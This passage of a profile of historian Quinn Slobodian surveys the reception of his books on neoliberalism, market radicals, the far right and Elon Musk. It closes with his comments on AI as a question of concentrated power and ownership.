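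Slobodian admitted taking some liberties with the label "Geneva School". But he pointed out that Haberler wrote his study of business cycles in Geneva and the League published it, that Mises turned to international order only after arriving there, and that Tumlir, Roessler and Petersmann worked at GATT for years. These facts show that the city mattered, but not quite that it had a school, and Slobodian conceded that Geneva offers nothing as stable as Chicago. He defended Geneva as a vantage point from which the century looks different.

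Adom Getachew, a political theorist, asked whether neoliberalism was a new form of empire rather than its successor. She also doubted that one could separate a world of rules from a world of races. A grotesque caricature of an Arab man and a beggar had appeared beside an editorial in which Tumlir criticised the New International Economic Order. Slobodian rejected her first point rather sharply, saying of *Globalists* that the link between neoliberalism and empire was "literally its whole subject". He thought calling the result empire would blur the real change that independence brought. He conceded her point about race and now questioned his treatment of Röpke as an exception, because his newer research had found similar arguments among other neoliberals.

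Tehila Sasson, a historian of Britain, wanted the book to cover more of the politics inside the state. She gave the example of Enoch Powell, a British politician who combined support for free markets with hostility to immigration and put his faith in the nation. Slobodian agreed that some neoliberals had always challenged the Geneva School's trust in international institutions.

Timothy Shenk, a historian of economic thought, compared the school with Henry Simons, an early Chicago economist. Simons also wanted fixed rules, but for a more democratic reason. Voters can tell whether a central bank has met a clear target. Shenk traced today's central banks partly to Simons and partly to Keynesians, and argued that many different interests built the present order. Slobodian replied that Simons had paid little attention to international questions. Still, the comparison shows that a preference for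 rules over experts need not come from a fear of voters.

Slobodian thought that all four had missed the book's worst gap, finance. Getachew had asked why the neoliberals lost in the 1940s and won in the 1980s. Part of her answer was the growing appeal of human rights. Slobodian's answer was that the American central bank sharply raised interest rates from 1979, which left indebted countries at the mercy of their creditors and the International Monetary Fund. He faulted himself for following his characters too closely, who worried about trade in goods and neglected flows of money. This is a large concession, because it means that the book explains what neoliberals wanted much better than why they prevailed.

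Another gap was the view from outside Europe and North America. Slobodian had hoped that others would use *Globalists* as a handbook for studying how governments elsewhere selected from these ideas. He and Dieter Plehwe, his other co-editor on *Nine Lives*, edited a volume on that subject, *Market Civilizations: Neoliberals East and South* (2022).

### Reception, and the effect of 2016

The book won the American Historical Association's George Louis Beer Prize for 2019, which honours work on European international history since 1895. By April 2023 it had sold more than 15,000 copies, a large number for an academic book, and had appeared in ten languages, according to Jacobson. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in a review excerpted on the history website Bunk, credited it with "a new frame for the history of this movement".

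Defenders of free markets also praised the book. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended it in Marginal Revolution's *Quinn Slobodian's Globalists* (2018) and concluded that a free world order needs a large legal apparatus, far more than a minimal state. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian and a member of the Mont Pelerin Society, called it a "brilliant, scholarly book" in her review *Marching Ordos*. Her main disagreement was with the ordoliberals, who in her view trusted too much in law. She argued that public opinion ultimately protects a liberal order, because Hungary, Turkey and Poland had shown how fast a popular leader can push judges aside.

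In Prospect's *Quinn Slobodian on taking on the crack-up capitalists* (2023), Slobodian said it was an "extraordinary misreading" for McCloskey to take him for an advocate of the schemes he was criticising. He also took some comfort from it, reasoning that if neoliberals recognised themselves in his description, he must have come close to the truth. McCloskey's review only partly supports his account. She recommends the book to readers who want to preserve liberalism, but she also writes that he is channelling the ordoliberals, which suggests she saw some distance between him and them.

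Other free-market reviewers were less friendly, and libertarian hostility grew after Slobodian's next book. Reason's *What Does 'Neoliberalism' Really Mean?* doubts that the interwar liberals have much to do with what people now call neoliberalism. An essay in the Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics, also titled *Globalists*, asks how Mises, who wanted a minimal state, could have helped inspire global economic government. A 1944 passage by Mises, which Slobodian quotes in *Imperium, Dominium, Terra*, his reply to seven legal scholars, weakens that objection. In it, Mises wrote that "force must be used to make debtors pay" and called for international tribunals over debts, money and taxes, backed by an international police force.

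Slobodian had finished most of the book before 2016, when he expected the existing order to continue and another Clinton to become president. Then Britain voted to leave the European Union, Donald Trump won the presidency, and "globalist" became a term of abuse on the right. He told Jacobson that the book became "talismanic" for two opposed groups. Neoliberals read it as a portrait of a lost world and as proof that unrestrained democracy leads to wreckage. Their critics, on the left and the right, used it as a guide to what they opposed.

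Some left-wing readers took *Globalists* as a case for the nation state. In a 2019 review, the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck used it to support his argument that neoliberals limit democracy to protect markets, and the British economist Grace Blakeley used it to argue against the European Union. Brandes objected that Slobodian himself tends to equate the nation state with democracy, although the neoliberals of the 1930s were also reacting to fascist nationalism. James makes a similar point about the neoliberals' motives. Governments in that decade were confiscating property from people because of their nationality, race or religion, so in his view defending property also meant defending human dignity.

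Slobodian accepted that he had left the book open to nationalists. He told Brandes that the harder question was whether democracy can exist above the nation, and suggested that international rules might lock in labour and environmental standards. He also partly accepted a complaint from Petersmann, one of the people he had written about, that the book plays down free movement within the European Union. In his reply to the legal scholars, he went further and argued against his own book. He had presented the New International Economic Order as the hopeful alternative, but no longer thought it was adequate because it demanded endless growth and promised nothing about inequality within countries.

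He also came to doubt that the votes of 2016 had set nationalists against neoliberals. After Thatcher warned in 1988 against a European "super-state", Ralph Harris, a Mont Pelerin Society member who had run Britain's first neoliberal think tank, founded the Bruges Group to campaign against one. Slobodian told Roufos that several neoliberals had given up on European institutions in the 1990s because they feared that socialists would take them over, and had gone back to the nation as the safer protector of capitalism.

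## How did he come to write about the tech right and AI?

Slobodian came to the tech right (the technology investors, founders and writers who back right-wing politics) through a question that *Globalists* had left open. When that book appeared in 2018, Spiro asked him how tax havens and special economic zones fitted a neoliberal plan for one legal order above all states. Slobodian answered that the two could work together, because the right that matters most to capital is the right to leave. If international law guarantees that owners can move their money abroad, governments have to compete for it, and each new haven adds a competitor. Someone who thinks like Hayek sees this competition, which critics call a race to the bottom, as evolution.

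### Exit in "Crack-Up Capitalism"

A zone, as Slobodian uses the word, is a territory with its own economic laws inside or beside a state. *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) examines the decades since the Cold War from the perspective of such places. Slobodian told Steinmetz-Jenkins (2023), in *The Market Radicals Who Want to Put an End to Democracy*, that he wanted to remind readers of the fragmentation in this period. Large states broke up, and governments created districts with custom-made laws to attract investors. The more familiar story of these decades is one of growing scale, with bigger trade agreements and longer supply chains.

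Slobodian argues that a group of market radicals took the zones as a model for escaping democracy. The most extreme, the anarcho-capitalists, want private companies to replace the state entirely. He had spent years insisting that neoliberals always need a state, so the book partly corrects his earlier emphasis.

Neoliberals began to look to Hong Kong in the late 1970s, when it was still a British crown colony. Singapore appealed to British supporters of Brexit, some of whom wanted a lightly regulated free port and others a firm law-and-order government. After Brexit, Conservative politicians also looked to Dubai, which Slobodian told Jacobson "boggles the mind". He concluded from these cities that democracy is in trouble because capitalism is working very well on its own terms, and other countries admire places where it thrives without elections. Many other writers on the crisis of democracy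 blame disinformation, populism or a capitalism that has produced a little too much inequality. Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai are awkward models for a country the size of Britain, however, because they are small trading centres that depend on business with much larger economies.

Some radicals want to create new countries. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, has suggested replacing today's 200 or so states with thousands that compete for money. Patri Friedman, Milton Friedman's grandson, promotes floating settlements on the high seas. The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan thinks online communities could grow into countries, as bitcoin was supposed to grow into money. Slobodian found some of Srinivasan's observations about online loyalties compelling, but he denies that bitcoin ever became real money and compares it to a Beanie Baby,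 a collectable toy that was briefly expensive.

South Africa is his example of what exit could mean on land. In 1986 the libertarians Leon Louw and Frances Kendall published *South Africa: The Solution*, with funding from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. It was the country's best-selling political book until Nelson Mandela's memoir. Louw and Kendall proposed breaking South Africa into hundreds of cantons on the Swiss model, each with its own laws and conditions of entry. Louw told Time magazine that the plan would let the tiger, meaning the black majority, out of the cage without whites getting eaten. Slobodian describes the result as a confederation of gated communities, in which the racial distribution of wealth would have survived the end of apartheid.

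Slobodian says this is not far from what happened, and notes that Louw later spoke at Orania, an all-white Afrikaner town. Slobodian has a point about wealth and gated communities, but South Africa remained a single state and gave everyone the vote, which the cantons were meant to make harmless.

Steinmetz-Jenkins objected that the book says little about how to resist all this. Slobodian replied that someone could write a counterpart about cooperatives and other small experiments on the left, but that the left also needs the strong state these radicals fear. A more damaging objection is that hardly anyone has built the new countries. The most advanced attempt he describes is in Honduras. He conceded to Jacobson that many techno-libertarian escape fantasies are only fantasies, and defended studying them as a kind of fever dream about a service economy. He also argues that such plans follow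 existing wealth, which makes them more likely than others to come true. That seems right for freeports and gated suburbs, but less convincing for cities at sea.

The book lost Slobodian the goodwill of libertarians who had admired *Globalists*. By his account in *Prospect*, members of the Mont Pelerin Society had respected him for knowing their debates and distinguishing between different positions. Now he was writing about people who wanted to abolish the state, some of whom had allied themselves with racists. More respectable academics resented the intellectual connections he drew between them and these people. Free-market think tanks published what he calls hit pieces. One complaint to an academic press accused him of defaming Mises, and he says a long investigation concluded that he had not misread Mises.

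### "Hayek's Bastards" and the new fusionism

*Hayek's Bastards* (2025) is about the alliance with racists. Slobodian began by asking what neoliberals thought they still had to do after communism collapsed. In Zone Books' *Jon Skolnik interviews Quinn Slobodian for Vanity Fair*, he recalls his surprise that they didn't think they had won. The welfare state was still large, and they saw feminism, affirmative action and above all environmentalism as socialism in new guises.

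Slobodian argues that some neoliberals answered demands for equality with claims about nature. He calls the resulting alliance the new fusionism, after the older American fusionism, which joined free-market thought to religious conservatism. According to Boston University's *Slobodian Speaks on the Uniting of Libertarians and Cultural Conservatives*, the new version relies on genetics, evolutionary psychology and IQ research. Its leading figures include Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and the anarcho-capitalist economist Murray Rothbard.

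Race, IQ and gold have different functions in this alliance. *Hayek's Bastards*, a review from CBHA, a Canadian business history association, summarises the argument that some libertarians of the 1990s believed markets work only among people of similar ethnicity and culture. This gave them a reason to restrict immigration while still defending free trade. They also claimed that intelligence differs by race, which made inequality look natural and spending to reduce it look futile. Gold was supposed to protect savings from governments that print money.

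Their views on gold also show how far the heirs had moved from their teachers. Mises valued gold for a practical reason, which was that governments cannot create more of it at will. A reviewer for The Political Quarterly contrasts this with a gold museum in Berlin that Slobodian describes, which invites visitors to touch the bars briefly, as if they could absorb correct monetary policy by touch.

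Slobodian first noticed the alliance at the Property and Freedom Society, founded by the anarcho-capitalist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. Financial advisers met Afrikaner nationalists, race scientists and revisionist historians of the Second World War there. Richard Spencer, later the face of the American alt-right, and the anti-immigration writer Peter Brimelow also took part. Slobodian began to trace the alliance's origins in 2016 and 2017, when the alt-right was in the news. He concluded that part of the new right grew out of neoliberalism and still wants to cut taxes and welfare, contrary to the common view that the new right is a revolt against neoliberalism.

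Hayek's defenders object most strongly to Slobodian's attempt to trace the far right's origins to Hayek. In Quillette's *A Baseless Attack on Friedrich Hayek’s Intellectual Legacy* (2026), one of them grants that Slobodian has insights into the far right but says this attempt fails even partly to establish the link. The same critic considers the book's warm reception misinformed, including the National Book Critics Circle Award for Criticism it won in March 2026. A reviewer for the Institute of Economic Affairs, the think tank Ralph Harris once ran, complains in the review *Hayek’s Bastards* that Slobodian spends two chapters searching Hayek and Mises for hints of racial prejudice. The free-market Mercatus Center's *Book Review* is friendlier, praising his research but questioning the exact relationship between neoliberalism and the far right.

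Slobodian's argument allows for some of this. His publisher's description, reprinted in Progressive Geographies' *Quinn Slobodian, Hayek’s Bastards* (2024), refers to people "reading and misreading" Hayek and Mises, and he calls their politics a mutant strain of neoliberalism. The Political Quarterly's reviewer accepts that description but still holds Hayek partly responsible for having shyly opened the door. There is strong evidence that free-market radicals and racists worked together, because they attended the same meetings. It is harder to show that Hayek's ideas led them there. A theory of cultural evolution can support several kinds of politics, and some of Hayek's readers became racists for reasons that had little to do with him.

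### From leaving the state to occupying it

By 2025 some people who had advocated leaving the state had found a use for it. In an interview with the historian Aro Velmet, Slobodian dated the change to around 2016. Peter Thiel had imagined new settlements in the Caribbean, then concluded it might be easier to occupy an existing state than to start one. Slobodian thinks calling Silicon Valley libertarian is out of date. Companies such as Palantir, which sells data analysis, and Anduril, which makes weapons, now compete openly for contracts with the national security state.

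Elon Musk is the main example in *Muskism: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026), which Slobodian wrote with Tarnoff. In Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power*, he says they were both exhausted by Musk in early 2025. But they wanted to know why investors kept rewarding someone who behaved so erratically.

Slobodian and Tarnoff took their method from the study of Henry Ford. In *Muskism as Fordism*, they explain that a German economist coined "Fordism" in 1926 and that French economists of the Regulation School revived the term in the 1970s. The French economists held that every phase of capitalism needs a way of making money and a set of institutions that keeps society stable enough for that to continue. Ford's kind of mass production needed customers, and high wages, collective bargaining and the welfare state supplied them. These institutions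 also gave workers a reason to accept factory work.

Slobodian and Tarnoff describe Muskism as a promise of sovereignty through technology. In a time of wars and broken supply chains, Musk offers batteries to households and satellites to armies so that they can rely less on others, but they then rely on him. Slobodian and Tarnoff call his partnership with government "state symbiosis" and the product he sells to it "sovereignty-as-a-service". He applies the same principle to his factories by bringing as much production as possible inside his own companies, whereas most manufacturers in the 2000s bought parts from suppliers around the world.

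The rocket company SpaceX is their clearest case. It lets a government do more than before, but Musk can cut off the service. In Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian (2026), *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism*, Tarnoff credits SpaceX with cutting the cost of putting mass into orbit by more than 90 per cent. Slobodian adds that it provides almost all of the American government's launch capacity and has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit for its Starlink internet service. He says Musk switched Starlink off for Ukrainian forces in late 2022 and crippled an offensive, though a reviewer for City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, treats this as an allegation. Farrell (2026), in *What would Muskism be without Musk?*, recalls that a senior Pentagon official had to plead with Musk personally to let Ukraine use the service.

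Tesla, Musk's car company, relied on more ordinary state support. It received a $465 million loan from the Obama administration, and regulatory credits still accounted for 43 per cent of its net income in the first three quarters of 2024.

Slobodian and Tarnoff are less sure what Musk offers everyone else. They find a "fan contract" in place of a social contract, in which loyal followers on his platform X get attention and sometimes money. They admit its appeal is limited. They treat DOGE, the cost-cutting office Musk led in Washington in early 2025, as a trial run at governing a whole society, and it failed when it threatened Social Security and Medicare. Musk has since turned to warning about immigrants and the demographic decline of white Europeans.

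The comparison between Muskism and Fordism has a serious gap. Fordism described many companies and countries, and the Regulation School analysed it only when it was already in crisis. Slobodian and Tarnoff have named a system that is still emerging, mostly from Elon Musk's businesses. Farrell, who finds the concept valuable, thinks the next step is to ask what Muskism would look like without Musk.

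### Objections from the right and the left

City Journal's reviewer argues that subsidies cannot explain Musk's success, because other companies could bid for the same contracts and apply for the same loans. This is true, but a company can be very good at building rockets and still depend on the state to buy them. Tarnoff's praise for SpaceX's engineering suggests that he and Slobodian don't think subsidies explain everything.

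The reviewer's charge of inconsistency is harder to answer, because Slobodian and Tarnoff praise President Biden's domestic agenda, which also gave private companies loans and tax credits. Slobodian told Bateman that the Tesla loan was probably a good kind of public-private partnership, since it served a public goal, the electric car. Tarnoff would prefer direct public investment and thinks loans and tax breaks are far too little for the energy transition. Their answers only partly resolve the inconsistency, because the loan Slobodian approves of also saved the company that made Musk powerful.

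City Journal also finds it telling that the book omits Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he argued that the company should serve the public as a nonprofit. Slobodian and his co-author might be expected to agree with that argument. The suit would have complicated their portrait of Musk, though he was by then building a competitor to OpenAI and had his own reasons to sue.

City Journal's reviewer thinks Slobodian and Tarnoff explain Musk away by his circumstances. The socialist critic Matt McManus makes almost the opposite complaint in *Elon Musk Represents the Right's New Reactionary Modernism* (Jacobin, 2026), where he argues that they concentrate on ideology and neglect the institutions that let Musk flourish. He also wanted more on Musk's relationship to the wider right. In their essay on Fordism, Slobodian and Tarnoff discuss Musk's strained alliances in Europe, where nationalist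 parties cannot easily defer to a meddling foreigner, but they say much less there about why the American right accepted him.

### What he says about AI

Slobodian's public statements on AI are mostly about power and ideology. He and Tarnoff describe Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, as an attempt to build an "anti-woke" model. Musk has connected it to Grokipedia, a right-wing version of Wikipedia, and hired people to guide its answers. They add that steering a model this way is difficult because its abilities come from the mass of text in its training data.

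In September 2026 the journalist Eduardo Porter quoted Slobodian in a Guardian article on opposition to AI data centres. According to Boston University's *Slobodian Discusses AI, Democracy, and Silicon Valley in ‘The Guardian’*, he said that Silicon Valley's leaders think like programmers and see the messiness of democracy as "only bad code". He thought they could feel safe whoever governs, because technology is the only American sector still globally dominant and profitable. But he added that democracy cares about the tech barons even if they don't care about it. The local campaigns against data centres support this last point better than they support his generalisation about how Silicon Valley's leaders think.

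In October 2026, Slobodian discussed human intelligence on NPR's podcast Code Switch. Boston University's *Slobodian Discusses the Politicization of IQ on NPR* quotes him comparing IQ to a credit score etched into a person's DNA. He cites Curtis Yarvin, a writer associated with the tech right, who has suggested that South Africa could require a minimum IQ for voting. Slobodian regards the obsession with IQ as a symptom of a deeper commitment to inequality, which connects the tech right to *Hayek's Bastards*.

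In "Rubio with Blue Hair", his contribution to a New York Review of Books symposium after the November 2026 midterm elections, Slobodian discusses AI only as a tool for making pictures. Boston University's *Slobodian Analyzes Post-Midterm Meme Culture in ‘The New York Review of Books’* summarises the piece as a comment on AI-generated and altered images that make Marco Rubio, Musk and other conservatives look like caricatures of progressives. Slobodian often finds it hard to tell whether the left or the right made the images, and takes this as a sign that "wokeness" is turning into material for parody and nostalgia.

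In these statements, his remedies are for concentrated ownership, and he does not assess whether AI systems could escape human control, or propose safety rules for the companies that develop them. In the Boston University interview about *Muskism*, he mentions antitrust oversight, democratic accountability and switching to Musk's competitors, but hopes people will rethink their relationship to technology altogether. His example is the classroom, where he thinks teaching cannot go on as usual when every student carries a machine that answers any question reasonably well.

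Slobodian was more specific when Bateman asked whether a progressive president might use AI to search the government's records for wrongdoing under Trump. He called it a terrible idea because he considers the centralised database the problem, whoever queries it. He would prefer local networks and data cooperatives. Tarnoff interpreted the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of AI as an attempt by the state to regain power over its suppliers. Slobodian agreed, but objected that an argument between the state and companies leaves out the workers. He pointed to a Spanish proposal to give employees their own board alongside the shareholders' board.
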